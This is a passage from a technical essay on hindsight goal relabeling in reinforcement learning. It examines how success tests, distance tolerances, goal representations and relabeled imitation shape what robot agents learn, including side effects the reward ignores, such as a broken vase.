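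Cross and colleagues prove only that harmful proxies exist, and note that they have not shown such proxies to be likely. Their definition of a catastrophic proxy is also demanding, since human value must end up at η or below however the optimizer chooses among the states with the highest proxy score. They prove in a lemma that every one of those states must therefore have a human value of η or below.

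The 2026 results do not address success tests, but the lemma has a direct consequence for them. HER's test gives many states the top score. If people rate even one of those states above η, such as one with the block on target and the vase intact, the test is not catastrophic at that level. This protection disappears if whole attempts are ranked by return instead of final states by the test. Only the fastest attempts then get the top score, and in the vase example all of them break the vase, so the 2026 results again point to speed as the source of the pressure.

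Another of their theorems shows that, in a world with finitely many states, the more outcomes people rate as perfect, the further a proxy has to depart from their values before it can be fully catastrophic. If people consider 9 of 100 states perfect, and their ratings have at least three levels, a fully catastrophic proxy must disagree with them about at least 10 states. Many differences between outcomes don't matter to anyone, and this is the basis of a first defence of incomplete goals.

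### The pen that may turn freely

A defender of relabeling can reply that goals are meant to leave things out. If a goal recorded everything, a robot asked to put a cup on a table would also have to put its elbow in a specified position. The benchmark by Plappert and colleagues includes a deliberate omission of this kind, in a task where a simulated hand has to turn a pen to a target orientation and, in one version, also move it to a target position. The test allows a position error of 5 centimetres and a rotation error of 0.1 radians, or about 6 degrees, but it ignores rotation about the pen's long axis. A pen looks much the same and writes equally well however far it has rolled around that axis, so a test that required a match there would fail the hand for an unimportant difference.

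In this task, the omission is in the test. The goal has seven numbers, three for position and four for the full rotation, but the test ignores the part of the rotation that doesn't matter. Two states can therefore have different achieved goals and still count as equally good. The second view needs a small correction, since success for the agent shrinks to what the test checks, which can be even less than what the goal records.

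The reply works for the pen because the designers would have accepted any rotation about that axis, but they would not have accepted just any state of the vase. The reward is the same in both cases, so an agent cannot tell a deliberate omission from an oversight. A deliberate omission can also become an oversight when the task changes. Rotation about the long axis would matter for a calligraphy pen with a flat nib, and a hand that held one wrongly could still pass a test written for ballpoints.

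Designers can also leave a feature out of the policy's input. In the 2017 experiments, Andrychowicz and colleagues gave the policy only the gripper's position, the relative positions of the object and the target, and the distance between the fingers. They restricted the input to make the policy easier to use on a physical robot. They left out the box's orientation, so a policy given the same input and trained to carry a full cup would have had no direct way to tell whether the cup was upright, even if the reward punished spills.

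### The same reward without relabeling

The more damaging reply to the second view is that relabeling does not cause the agent's indifference to the vase. An agent trained on the same reward without HER is equally indifferent. The direct route still returns −9.1 and the careful route −12.3, so the best policy is the same with or without relabeled data. Andrychowicz and colleagues used the same sparse reward for DDPG with and without HER, and the shaped rewards of 2017 also depended only on the object's position. The large share of relabeled steps in a training batch does not matter either, because rewards for the original steps depend on the same three coordinates.

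This reply correctly identifies the reward as the source of the indifference, but relabeling affects which rewards designers can use. Suppose the designers keep the block's three coordinates as the goal but want the test to also require an unbroken vase. A state with a broken vase then fails the test for every goal, so no mapping can meet HER's condition that f_m(s)(s) = 1 for every state. The algorithm would still run, since it only has to recompute the reward, but it could no longer turn every attempt into a success. To keep that guarantee, designers must either make the vase part of the goal or leave it out of the test.

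Requirements about how the agent reached its goal are harder to include. If a robot crosses a rug without leaving a mark, no mapping from the final state alone can show that it was there. Designers who don't relabel can score an attempt on anything they can observe during it. Human ratings are also harder to use with relabeling, because a person judging attempts by eye would have to judge each one again for every substitute goal. Plappert and colleagues call a reward function that programs can recompute for different goals a "necessary requirement" for methods like HER.

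The difficulty grows when the state is a camera image. *ACTRCE* (2019) objects that a mapping from states to goals "is not simple to construct". An agent can reach an object from many directions, and the final image is different for each. No selection of raw pixels represents what these images have in common. Andrychowicz and colleagues had found their assumption easy to satisfy, but their simulator reported the position of every object. Where that information is available, coordinates are the easiest goals to use, and a designer who chooses them for convenience may leave out more of the intended task than a designer who starts from the task itself. Relabeling plausibly affects design in this way, though none of these papers measures the effect.

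Relabeling also makes incomplete rewards effective, as the 2017 robot tasks showed. An agent that never learns to bring the block to the target may knock over a vase by accident, but it has not learned to go through the vase as a shortcut. With HER, the same reward can produce an agent skilled enough to find that shortcut. This problem comes from the agent's greater capability, so it applies to any method that makes sparse rewards learnable, including better exploration or human demonstrations. Unlike these methods, relabeling also requires goals that a program can read from a state.

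## The view that a better goal representation repairs the definition

According to the third view, FetchPush's goal does leave the vase out, but only because of a poor choice of features, which designers can correct by adding the vase to the goal.

Suppose the goal has four numbers, three for the block's position and a fourth, v, which is 1 if the vase is intact and 0 if it is broken. The success test requires the block to be within 5 centimetres of the target and v to match. Relabeling works as before, but an attempt that breaks the vase can become a relabeled success only for a goal with v = 0. If every desired goal has v = 1, the direct route never succeeds and has a value of −50, while the careful route still has a value of −12.3. An agent with accurate value estimates therefore steers around the vase, and would do so even if the detour were much longer.

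This repair doesn't cover conditions on the path, or anything the designers overlooked or can't measure. Otherwise it works, so the third view depends on how designers can find the right features and what problems arise from recording too many.

### What success means for different kinds of goal

| Goal | A state succeeds if | How this can miss the intended task |
|---|---|---|
| Block coordinates | the block is near the target | the vase may be broken |
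| Full state | everything in the state matches | a well-placed block fails because the arm is elsewhere |
| Camera image | the pixels match | shadows count, and small objects hardly do |
| Learned code | two images have similar codes | training may have dropped something important |

When the goal is a full state, designers don't have to choose which features to include. Park, Frans and colleagues (2024) used such goals in *OGBench*, a benchmark for offline learning, where an agent trains on a fixed set of recorded attempts. They say they use the whole state, rather than a part of it such as the agent's position, because this makes the objective "fully unsupervised". The agent learns to get from any state to any other in as few steps as possible.

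Park and colleagues' formula rewards only an exact match with the goal. Exact matches almost never happen in a continuous world, and they acknowledge that the formula is not strictly well-defined there. They test agents with a separate success criterion for each task, so someone still has to decide what counts as reaching the goal, even though the training objective does not require that decision.

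### The cost of recording too much

Suppose the designers of the pushing task add the positions of the gripper, wrist and elbow to the goal, which now has 12 coordinates instead of 3. They keep the hand-set tolerance of 5 centimetres and measure ordinary Euclidean distance. If every coordinate is off by 2 centimetres, the distances are

√(3 × 2²) ≈ 3.5 cm with 3 coordinates, and √(12 × 2²) ≈ 6.9 cm with 12.

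The block is in the same place in both cases, but the state passes the first test and fails the second. It would fail the second even if the block were perfectly placed, because the nine arm coordinates alone add up to a distance of 6.0 centimetres. To pass, the robot has to take more steps to move its elbow back to a position that doesn't matter to the task. Raising the tolerance to 7 centimetres would let this state pass, but it would also accept a block almost 7 centimetres from the target if the arm were in the right place.

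Relabeling adds the same requirement throughout the training data. The elbow's position at the end of an attempt becomes part of the substitute goal, so the agent practises reproducing arm positions it reached by accident.

*Self-supervised Visual Reinforcement Learning with Object-centric Representations* (2020) gives a related reason to avoid using full states as goals when the task is to move an object. The agent's reward depends on comparisons within the goal space, so the goal space largely determines how hard the task is to learn. The paper proposes learning a goal space with a separate part for each object.

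### Distance in a learned code as the reward

A robot outside a simulator may have only a camera, so the easiest goal to give it is a picture of the desired scene. Comparing pictures pixel by pixel works badly because it doesn't show the agent which of two positions is closer to the goal. If a puck covers 25 pixels, moving it clear of its old position changes 50 pixels, whether it moved 5 centimetres or 50.

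Nair, Pong and colleagues (2018), in *Visual Reinforcement Learning with Imagined Goals*, measured distance in a learned code instead. They trained a variational autoencoder, a pair of neural networks in which an encoder e compresses an image into a short list of numbers and a decoder rebuilds the image from that list. For a current image s and a goal image g, the reward was

r = −‖e(s) − e(g)‖,

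the negative distance between the two codes. This is a shaped reward with no success test or tolerance, so success becomes a matter of degree.

Their relabeling also differs from HER. Half of the substitute goals came from later in the same attempt, but the training program drew the rest at random from the range of codes the autoencoder had learned. A random code may not match anything the robot achieved, so a step relabeled with one may not be part of a successful attempt, even though its distance is computed correctly.

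On a physical arm that pushed a puck, the method left the puck an average of 4.5 centimetres from its goal over 15 test attempts, compared with 14.9 centimetres for HER with pixel distance. In simulation, the method performed nearly as well as an agent with access to the true positions of objects. Nair and colleagues also tried a weighted distance, which had a clearer mathematical meaning because it measured how probable the goal's code was given the current image. They used the plain distance because it worked much better, so they chose the meaning of "close" by how well the agent learned from it.

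A code like this can lose a small object that matters. The autoencoder's training balances errors in the rebuilt pixels against a penalty on the amount of information in the code. In a 64 × 64 image, a puck might cover 25 pixels, or 0.6 percent of the picture. If encoding the puck's position increases the penalty more than it reduces the pixel errors, training favours leaving it out. Images that differ only in the puck's position would then have the same code, and the agent would earn the maximum reward as soon as the arm matched the goal image. The definition of success would again omit something important, this time without a designer having chosen to omit it.

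Wang, Narasimhan and colleagues (2020), in *ROLL*, observed similar behaviour in Skew-Fit, a later method that also computes its reward from a code of the whole scene. In two tasks where an arm had to push a puck past barriers, the goal images showed the arm and the puck in different places. The trained policy lined up the arm and left the puck where it was. Wang and colleagues argue that including the arm's position in the code distorted the reward. They do not claim that the code left out the puck. A code that includes both objects still weights one against the other, so a large arm can affect the reward more than a small puck.

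To fix this, they removed the arm from the images used for the reward. The robot first waved its arm around an empty scene so that a network could learn which pixels belonged to the arm. The program then erased those pixels and the fixed background, and encoded what remained. The policy still saw the whole scene, including the arm. Distances in the new encoding followed the true distances between objects far more closely in all five test tasks. The agent beat Skew-Fit in four of them and did about equally well at opening a door.

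The arm often hid the puck, so erasing the arm left an almost empty image. Wang and colleagues added a network with a memory of earlier frames. In a test that deleted 85 percent of the puck's pixels, this network, trained to handle such gaps, located the puck with an average error of about 1 centimetre, compared with 3.1 centimetres without the memory. A mapping from a single image to a goal would have failed when the puck was hidden, even if it was designed to use the right features.

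ROLL is good evidence for the third view, because changing what the reward compares moved the agent's behaviour closer to the intended task. However, the improvement relied on the researchers' assumption that goals in object manipulation usually concern movable objects and not the arm. If a designer also wanted the arm to finish clear of the table, the corrected reward would not measure whether it did.

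Language can also pick out the features that matter, since an instruction to put tape in a bowl doesn't specify where the robot's elbow should be. A judge, rather than a distance, then determines success. Xu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Hindsight for VLA Reinforcement Learning*, used a vision-language model, which processes both video and text, to write an instruction that a failed robot attempt did satisfy. In a separate query, the model scored the whole group of attempts against this instruction, giving 1 for success, 0 for failure and 0.5 if it was unsure. It could also answer that an attempt had accomplished nothing, so HER's guarantee that every attempt succeeds at some goal no longer held. On a physical arm, success at the original instruction rose from 0 to 56 percent within 160 training attempts, while the same learning algorithm without relabeling reached 22 percent.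 A judge might mark an attempt down for knocking over a cup on the way to the bowl, which a distance between coordinates cannot do. But the model received only the video and a list of objects, and the instruction to put tape in the bowl doesn't mention the cup.

### Dual goal representations

Park, Mann and Levine (2025), in *Dual Goal Representations*, proposed a code based on how the world works instead of how it looks. They describe a goal by how long it takes to get there from every possible state. If V*(s, g) is the best discounted return from state s when reaching goal g pays 1, the temporal distance d*(s, g) is defined by

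V*(s, g) = γ^d*(s, g),

where γ is the discount factor. If actions have predictable outcomes, d* is simply the number of steps on the shortest path. The dual representation of g is the function that gives d*(s, g) for every state s.

In the four-cell corridor, this function is a list of four numbers. Goal 3 has the code (3, 2, 1, 0) because it is three steps from cell 0, two from cell 1, and so on. Goal 1 has the code (1, 0, 1, 2).

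Park and colleagues prove two results about these codes. One, the sufficiency theorem, is that a policy that receives only the current state and the dual code can do as well as the best policy with access to the goal itself. The proof constructs a policy that calculates, for each action, the expected value of γ^d over the possible next states, where d is the next state's distance listed in the code. The policy then chooses the action with the highest result. This is the best action because γ^d is, by definition, the best return available from the next state. In cell 1, with the code (3, 2, 1, 0) and γ = 0.98, moving right leads to a state with value 0.98 and moving left leads to one with value 0.98³ ≈ 0.94, so the policy moves right.

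The noise-invariance theorem concerns environments where the same underlying state can produce many different observations, such as photographs of one scene under changing light. Two goal observations from the same underlying state have the same dual code, because the reward in this setting depends only on whether the underlying states match. The best return from any starting point is therefore the same for both goals, and so is the distance.

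This proof assumes a reward that already treats the two photographs as the same goal. The theorem shows that the code is consistent with a given definition of success, but it does not help anyone choose one. A broken vase also isn't noise in the theorem's sense, because it stays broken, whereas noise can vary freely while the underlying state remains the same.

With exact state matching, a dual code gives every state a different code. Each state is at distance zero from itself and at least one step from any other, so no two states have the same list of distances. The code distinguishes a broken vase from an intact one, as the designers want, but it also distinguishes every position of the elbow and every rotation of the pen. It records whatever affects how long a goal takes to reach, whether or not anyone cares about it.

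Dual codes also play a different role from the codes of Nair and colleagues. The policy and the value estimates receive the dual code as a description of the goal, but the reward still depends on whether the agent reached the original goal state. Changing the code affects how easily the agent learns from the goal but does not change the test for success.

Park and colleagues showed this with the puzzle Lights Out, in which pressing a button switches its own colour and that of its neighbours, and the agent has to produce a given pattern. They coded each goal pattern as its exact distances from 64 random patterns. Each pattern had its own code, so the code gave the agent no more information than the pattern itself, and success still meant producing the pattern. Even so, the agent learned much faster and solved more puzzles.

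Exact distances are hard to compute in larger tasks, so they trained a network to estimate V*(s, g) as the product of a state code and a goal code, and used the goal code as the representation. During training, they relabeled the goal as the current state 20 percent of the time, a later state from the same attempt 50 percent of the time, and a random state from the data the rest of the time. They then combined the codes with three learning algorithms on 13 tasks from OGBench, in which simulated robots crossed mazes, dribbled a ball or handled objects. The table gives average success rates in percent.

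| Learning algorithm | Original goals | Best earlier learned code | Dual code |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCIVL, a value-learning method | 34 | 35 | 41 |
| CRL, a contrastive method | 33 | 30 | 39 |
| GCFBC, a form of relabeled imitation | 20 | 23 | 23 |

The averages hide large differences between tasks. With GCIVL, success at moving two cubes rose from 35 to 60 percent, but success at dribbling fell from 47 to 31. On seven tasks with camera images, the dual code had the best or joint best result in five. On the other two, both visual puzzles, it and every other learned code scored 0, while the original images scored 22 and 65. Park and colleagues suspect that the network design is the cause, because a learned code requires the network to process the goal image separately from the current one. When they imposed the same separation on the original images, the scores also fell to 0.

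### A test with exact distances

If dual codes help because they describe distances well, exact distances should help even more. *Do Better Goal Representations Improve Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning?* tests this in the maze tasks, where searching outward from each cell gives exact shortest-path lengths. The researchers replaced the learned dual code with each goal's distances from 64 or 256 sampled landmarks and kept everything else the same.

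The exact and learned codes were statistically indistinguishable in six of nine comparisons. The exact code did better in two, by 6.4 and 19.5 percentage points, and worse in one, by 8.2 points. Over the five mazes run with GCIVL, the exact code averaged 48 percent and the learned code 51 percent.

The researchers then deliberately damaged the exact code. In one version, they added strong noise only to the largest distances. The code still ranked nearby goals almost perfectly, but it ranked the farthest quarter partly in reverse. In a large maze with a four-legged "ant" robot, success fell by 6.4 points with GCIVL and 5.1 with CRL, and neither drop was distinguishable from chance. They don't claim the effect is exactly zero, because some of their margins of error extend beyond the five-point tolerance they had set.

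Finally, they gave every maze cell a code of random numbers with no information about distance. On the same maze with GCIVL, it did as well as the others:

| What the policy receives about the goal | Success rate (%) |
|---|---|
| Raw goal state | 15.7 |
| Learned dual code | 32.2 |
| Exact distances | 30.0 |
| Random numbers for each cell | 31.9 |

Learned codes improved on the raw state here, but apparently not because they described distance, since a distinct label for each place was enough. The ant's state has 29 numbers, only two of which give its position. The exact and random codes depend only on the cell that contains the goal, so they leave out the goal's joint angles, and this did not reduce success. The full state therefore specified more than was needed for reaching places in this maze.

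The agent's description of its own state mattered much more. Attaching the same kind of random code to the current state instead of the goal made a difference of 39.6 points. A simpler change, adding waves of different frequencies computed from the robot's coordinates, raised success with the learned dual code from 32.2 to 83.9 percent.

One result goes against the conclusion that accurate goal codes don't matter. When the network could weigh the landmark distances according to the agent's current state, success with exact distances rose from 30.0 to 63.2 percent, while success with the learned code rose only to 36.1. Accurate distances can therefore help if the network has a suitable way to use them. On the goal side, the study covers only mazes with numerical states, and its changes to the network did not help in the two object-handling tasks tested.

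### Goal-reaching and the intended task

Both sets of experiments measure how often an agent reaches OGBench's goals, but not whether it does what else a designer would have wanted. In a maze, reaching the goal is nearly all a designer would want, because there is little for the robot to damage. In the object-handling tasks, an agent could reach the goal and still cause unwanted side effects, which the success rate would reflect only if the task's criterion covered them.

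The finding that random codes work as well as exact ones therefore doesn't refute the third view, because it concerns the goal description given to the policy, whereas the vase repair changed the success test. Designers could replace each combination of block position and vase condition with an arbitrary label, and the agent would still have an incentive to spare the vase as long as the test checked its condition. For the same reason, the higher scores of dual codes don't show that a better representation brings the definition of success closer to the intended task.

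A direct experiment would train the same agent with and without the vase in its goal, then count broken vases. The work on camera images comes closest, because the researchers scored their agents on true object positions that the reward never used, but they still had to decide which positions to count. In simulation, Nair and colleagues included the arm's distance from its goal, while Wang and colleagues counted only the object's distance. A robot that delivers the puck but leaves its arm in the wrong place scores perfectly on the second measure but not on the first. Training on more images cannot determine which measure the designers meant.

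## When relabeled data change what the agent learns

In HER, the designers fix the objective through the reward function, and relabeled attempts are extra data for it. The view that relabeling leaves success unchanged depends on this setup. Other methods drop the reward and train the policy to copy relabeled attempts. The relabeled data then define the objective, so different data lead to different behaviour even if every label is true.

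### Two losses for the same step

In value learning, a network estimates Q(s, a, g), the future reward for taking action a in state s when the goal is g. With DQN, Andrychowicz and colleagues train this network to reduce the squared error

L_value = (Q(s, a, g) − y)², where y = r(s′, g) + γ max_a′ Q(s′, a′, g).

The target y follows the same rule as the updates in the corridor example and uses the same goal in every term. A copy of the step with substitute goal g′ therefore has its own target, which is why the entries for different goals stayed separate in that example.

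Relabeled imitation has no reward and no value estimates. Its best-known form is goal-conditioned supervised learning (GCSL), and *Autonomous Learning From Success and Failure* gives an objective equivalent to minimizing

L_imitation = −log π(a | s, g′),

averaged over the recorded steps. Here π(a | s, g′) is the probability that the policy assigns to the recorded action, and g′ is a goal that the attempt reached later. The loss is zero if the policy is certain to repeat the recorded action, and it grows as that probability falls. Nothing in the formula depends on how long the attempt took to reach g′ or what happened on the way.

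Value learning and imitation both use the fact that the agent took action a and later reached g′. Value learning compares the action's estimated value with those of the alternatives, whereas imitation makes the action more likely without this comparison.

### Two routes to the same cell

Suppose an agent on a grid makes two attempts from the same starting cell, and both end in the same wrong cell. One attempt moves up first and takes 3 steps. The other moves right first and takes 7, and the two routes have no cells in common between start and finish. The training program relabels both attempts with their final cell. As in the corridor, the last step earns 0 and every other step earns −1, so with a discount factor of 0.98 the returns are

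−1 − 0.98 = −1.98 for 3 steps, and −(1 − 0.98⁶)/(1 − 0.98) ≈ −5.71 for 7 steps.

An agent with accurate value estimates moves up. What an agent learns by imitation depends on how many recordings of each route it sees. If p is the probability of moving up, and the data contain n short attempts and k long ones, the total loss at the starting cell is −n log p − k log(1 − p). This is lowest at p = n/(n + k), the share of short attempts in the data.

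| First action | Steps | Value | Imitation, one recording of each route | Imitation, one short and nine long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up | 3 | −1.98 | 50% | 10% |
| Right | 7 | −5.71 | 50% | 90% |

The imitating agent averages 5 steps in the first case and 6.6 in the second, while value learning leads to the 3-step route in both. If the imitating agent always chose its most probable action, it would take the long route every time in the second case.

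The rule for drawing substitute goals can shift these shares. Suppose the program instead picks a later cell at random from each attempt. For the first step, it would pick the shared final cell one time in three from the short attempt and one time in seven from the long one. With one recording of each, the policy would move up 70 percent of the time, favoring the shorter route because of how the goals were sampled.

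### Side effects in the recorded attempts

The same difference affects how often the agent causes damage. Suppose ten attempts push a block to the same spot, and two go straight through the vase while eight go around it. An agent that imitates these attempts breaks the vase on about 20 percent of its trips there. An agent that learns accurate values breaks it every time, because the direct route is shorter. Imitation is safer here only because most of the recorded attempts avoided the vase. If eight of the ten had broken it, the imitating agent would break it about 80 percent of the time.

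Imitation can also preserve damage that has no benefit, because it copies whatever is common in the data. If half the attempts take a slow, wide swing that knocks a cup off the table, the imitating agent learns to swing wide half the time. Value learning drops the swing because it wastes steps, but keeps side effects that save time.

This weakens the earlier defence that relabeling is not responsible for the agent's indifference to the vase. The defence holds for value learning, where the reward explains the indifference, but relabeled imitation uses no reward. Relabeling turns every attempt into an example to copy, including the clumsy and destructive ones, whereas without it the agent could copy only the attempts that reached their desired goals.

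### Relabeling as matching a distribution

Zhang and Stadie (2022), in *Understanding Hindsight Goal Relabeling from a Divergence Minimization Perspective*, give a mathematical account of what each method optimizes. A divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another. In their account, the distribution to match is that of the relabeled data,

p_data(s, a, g) = ρ(s, a) p⁺(g | s, a),

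where ρ(s, a) is how often the recorded attempts take action a in state s, and p⁺(g | s, a) is how often they later reach g, with more distant arrivals counting less. The policy's distribution is p(g) ρ(s) π(a | s, g): draw a goal, draw a recorded state, and let the policy choose the action.

Zhang and Stadie show that minimizing the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of this distance, gives the imitation loss above. The divergence contains the logarithm of the ratio between the two distributions, and only the factor π(a | s, g) depends on the policy, so minimizing the divergence means minimizing the average of −log π(a | s, g) over the relabeled data. Relabeled imitation therefore trains the policy to resemble past behaviour. In the two-route example, discounting later arrivals by 0.98 per step would raise the short route's share only from 50 to 52 percent.

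They also show that HER's value learning is a special case of a related objective. Without a constant, it is the average over relabeled data of

½(Q(s, a, g) + 1 − γQ_next)² − (1 − γ)Q(s, a, s′),

where Q_next is the expected value after the step for the same goal g. The squared term treats every later state g as at least one more step away, with a reward of −1. The other term raises the value of action a for reaching s′, the state that came immediately after it.

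For that goal, the recorded action must be optimal, because no route can be shorter than one step. For goals further ahead, the recorded action is often a poor choice. In the long route above, each move was the best way to reach the next cell, but moving right was a bad first move toward the final cell. Zhang and Stadie conclude that HER also imitates, but only the best of what the agent has done.

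"Best" here means fastest. If the goal is a block's position, an action that moves the block two centimetres and breaks a vase is still the fastest way to get the block to its new position. The result explains why HER avoids copying detours, but it does not rule out side effects.

In one paper's experiments, value learning outperformed imitation on relabeled data. Adding the imitation loss to value learning hurt performance when the loss applied to every relabeled action, and helped only when it was limited to actions that, according to the value estimates, brought the agent closer to the goal. Rewards of −1 and 0 also worked significantly better than rewards of 0 and 1, although both pairs express the same success test.

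### Learning from the goal the agent missed

GCSL also discards the desired goal. If an agent sets out for point B and ends at C, GCSL trains it to repeat its actions when the goal is C, but keeps no record that those actions failed to reach B. *Autonomous Learning From Success and Failure* argues that this makes bad habits self-reinforcing. An agent that drifts to the right collects attempts that end on the right, relabels them as successes for goals on the right, and copies them.

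The paper's remedy, GCSL-NF, evaluates each attempt twice. A network estimates the probability P(g | s, a) that action a in state s leads to the neighbourhood of goal g. Relabeled steps push this estimate towards 1 for goals the attempt reached. For the original goal g, a further loss applies:

L_original = γ^(T−t) H(P(g | s_t, a_t), c(s_T, g)).

The closeness score c ranges from 0 to 1, with higher values meaning that the final state s_T was closer to the goal g. H is the cross-entropy, an error measure that is smallest when the estimate equals the score. If the attempt ended far from g, the score is near 0 and training lowers the estimate for its actions for that goal. The discount factor gives earlier actions less weight.

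The closeness score comes from another network, which learns to distinguish pairs of states that the agent visited within a few steps of each other from pairs that were further apart or came from different attempts. The recorded data therefore help to define what counts as close to the goal, whereas in HER the designers define it. States visited by a random policy produced a smaller neighbourhood than states visited by an optimal one, but the difference was noticeable only when "close" meant within 25 steps. It was negligible at the 5 steps used in the main experiments.

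The researchers tested GCSL-NF on five two-dimensional tasks with discrete actions, with five training runs per method. Its average results matched or exceeded those of five other methods, including two that use HER. In a version of the pushing task, it was the only method that learned reliably. In a separate test on navigation around an obstacle, the researchers trained the agent with each kind of feedback alone. It got stuck with only relabeled goals and improved slowly with only original goals. Using both worked best, and the loss for the original goal made up a growing share of the total loss as training progressed.

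To test habits more directly, the researchers trained each policy to move right, whatever the goal, for 10 updates before normal training. GCSL and a weighted version of it never recovered, while GCSL-NF performed almost as well as an agent without the bias. HER with DQN didn't recover either, although it learns values and keeps the original goals. Having separate targets for each goal helps little if the agent never collects the attempts it needs to learn from.

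In another test, the desired goals moved to the diagonally opposite room of a four-room building after 20,000 episodes. GCSL-NF returned to its earlier accuracy, while HER with DQN adapted but ended further from its goals.

Some of GCSL-NF's advantage in these comparisons may come from how the researchers set up or trained the other methods. The reward for the HER methods depended on straight-line distance, which can be misleading in a building with walls. On FetchPush with continuous actions, HER with DDPG failed to learn at all, even though the same combination solved a similar task almost perfectly in 2017.

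In a simulated car task, the goal specified a position and a velocity of zero. Contrastive reinforcement learning brought the car to the right position but tended to neglect its velocity. The paper's explanation is that this method learns by comparing later states in one attempt with random states from others. Position distinguishes these states well, but velocity varies in much the same way in every attempt. Including a feature in the goal therefore does not guarantee that training gives it much weight.

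### Copying past actions while learning values

*GCHR* combines imitation with value learning. Its policy maximizes

Q(s, a, g) + α log π(a_t | s, g′) − β D(prior, π),

averaged over recorded steps, with a_t the recorded action and α and β the weights of the added terms. The α term rewards copying relabeled actions. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the policy for the desired goal and a "prior", the average of what a slightly older policy would do for goals visited during the attempt. An agent that has never reached a distant goal is thereby drawn towards actions that might bring it to a stopping point on the way.

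The researchers compared GCHR with standard HER on simulated robot tasks, using five training runs per method. The table gives average success rates in percent.

| Task | DDPG with HER | SAC with HER | GCHR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move the gripper to a point | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Push a block | 10.2 | 9.4 | 60.5 |
| Pick up and place a block | 15.3 | 10.8 | 35.4 |
| Move the hand's fingertips | 23.4 | 17.6 | 75.5 |

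The table's comparison on the pushing task may reflect shorter training, because GCHR succeeded at the same task 99.5 percent of the time in a separate test of α, the weight on copying relabeled actions. That result used the default setting of α = 1. Weights of 0.2 and 3 gave 96.4 and 97.6 percent, so performance depended little on how strongly the policy copied those actions. When the researchers removed one added term at a time, the prior mattered more than the copying.

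GCHR's theoretical analysis assumes that an agent in any state that satisfies a partial goal can reach every other state that satisfies it. An irreversible side effect violates this assumption. If the goal is for the block to be on the target, it is satisfied whether the vase is intact or broken, but the agent cannot repair a broken vase.

When outcomes are partly random, relabeling can also make a lucky outcome look like the result of a reliable method. If a throw lands in a distant bin once in a hundred tries, relabeling makes that bin the substitute goal only for the try that landed there. *GCHR* reports that methods based only on imitation were highly sensitive to random noise added to the actions in FetchPush, and attributes this to the methods' assumption that actions have predictable results.

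### How goals interfere in a shared network

HER gives each goal a separate target, but one network has to fit all of them. Suppose a network has so little capacity that it cannot distinguish the desired goal from a substitute goal and must return the same value for both. For a certain action, the correct value is −50 for the desired goal, which the action never leads to, and 0 for the substitute goal. With four relabeled copies for each original step, the estimate with the lowest squared error is the average,

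(4 × 0 + 1 × (−50))/5 = −10.

With eight copies, it is −50/9 ≈ −5.6. Every label is correct, but the action looks far better for the desired goal than it is, and more relabeled data increase the error. Real networks fall between this extreme and a table with separate entries, so the earlier defence that more data would correct such errors holds only if enough of the data have the right goal.

The 2017 experiments on the share of relabeled data are consistent with this. Andrychowicz and colleagues got the best results with four or eight substitute goals per step, which left 20 or 11 percent of the buffer with original goals. Performance fell when that share was smaller. But the agent learned pushing and lifting almost perfectly with any number of substitute goals from the same episode. It learned sliding almost perfectly only when the substitute goals came from later in the episode.

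*GCHR* was much less sensitive to the share of relabeled data and performed well at 20, 50, 80 and even 100 percent. This is possibly because its prior continues to guide the policy for the desired goal, but the researchers did not test this explanation separately.

### States that achieve many goals

Choosing substitute goals becomes harder when a state satisfies several unrelated goals. *Goal-Conditioned Agents that Learn Everything All at Once* studies this in Craftax, a game in which the agent gathers materials, makes tools and explores dungeons. At a single moment, the agent may have made a stone pickaxe, be holding five pieces of wood and be standing next to a furnace, and each of these is a separate goal.

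The paper describes HER as assuming that each state achieves one unique goal. HER's formal condition is weaker, since m(s) can be any goal that s satisfies. But a mapping that returns one goal still leaves out the others, so a relabeled attempt may include the wood goal but not the pickaxe goal. For their HER baseline, the researchers instead drew substitute goals at random from all the goals the agent had achieved. The best mixture they found added one copy with an achieved goal and one with a goal drawn at random from the full set, whether or not the agent had achieved it.

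Their own method, LEO, avoids the choice by training on every goal at every step. The network receives only the state and returns a value for each action under each goal, and each goal g has its own loss:

L_g = (r(s′, g) + γ max_a′ Q_g(s′, a′) − Q_g(s, a))².

Learning about 512 goals with LEO was only 34 percent slower than learning about a single goal. The obvious way to get the same information is to relabel every step with all 512 goals, which was 264 times slower than LEO.

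LEO has a correct reward and a separate output for every goal, which comes close to the separation that the first view relies on, but the goals still interfered with each other. Averaged over the 512 goals, LEO did better than value learning with HER, but it often did worse on easy goals. On a simpler version of the game with 136 goals, it did worse than HER overall. The researchers think this happens because LEO's network does not receive the goal as an input, so it has to compute outputs for all goals at once and each goal gets only part of the network's capacity.

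A remedy called Dual LEO adds a second network that, unlike LEO, receives the goal and can devote its full capacity to it. One version chooses actions from a weighted average of the two networks' values, with a weight of 0.3 for LEO. When trained alone, the second network never succeeded at collecting coal. When the two were combined, LEO learned to collect coal early but not well, and the second network learned a strong policy from LEO's occasional successes. After a billion steps on the full game, this version collected coal in 57 percent of attempts at that goal, averaged over five training runs, but it still never made an iron pickaxe.

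## What the distance threshold counts as arrival

Even when a goal records the right features, designers still have to set the distance threshold ε, which determines how close counts as a match. HER applies the same ε to original and substitute goals, so ε determines which steps earn a reward of 0 in both kinds of record. The right value depends on what the task is for. A block 4 centimetres from its target may be close enough if the robot is clearing a path, but not if it is lining up parts for assembly.

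### What the published tolerances accept

In 2017, Andrychowicz and colleagues counted a trained agent as successful if it got the object within 7 centimetres of the target when pushing or lifting, or within 20 centimetres when sliding. These tolerances are large compared with the objects, which were 5 centimetres wide. A box that stops 7 centimetres to one side of its target leaves a 2-centimetre gap between itself and the space it was supposed to fill. At 5 centimetres it sits right beside that space, and at 1 centimetre it covers four fifths of it.

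In the pushing task, the program draws targets from a 30 by 30 centimetre square, the same size as in FetchPush. For a target away from the edges, the test accepts any position within a circle of area πε², out of the square's 900 square centimetres.

| Tolerance | Accepted area | Share of the square |
|---|---|---|
| 1 cm | 3.1 cm² | 0.35% |
| 5 cm | 78.5 cm² | 8.7% |
| 7 cm | 153.9 cm² | 17% |

A referee for NIPS 2017 (now NeurIPS) questioned the 20-centimetre tolerance. The referee thought the robot in the video placed objects much more accurately than that, and asked how 20 centimetres compared with the robot's workspace. Sliding targets came from a 60-by-60-centimetre square, so the test accepted about 35 percent of the target area. The published paper kept the 20-centimetre tolerance.

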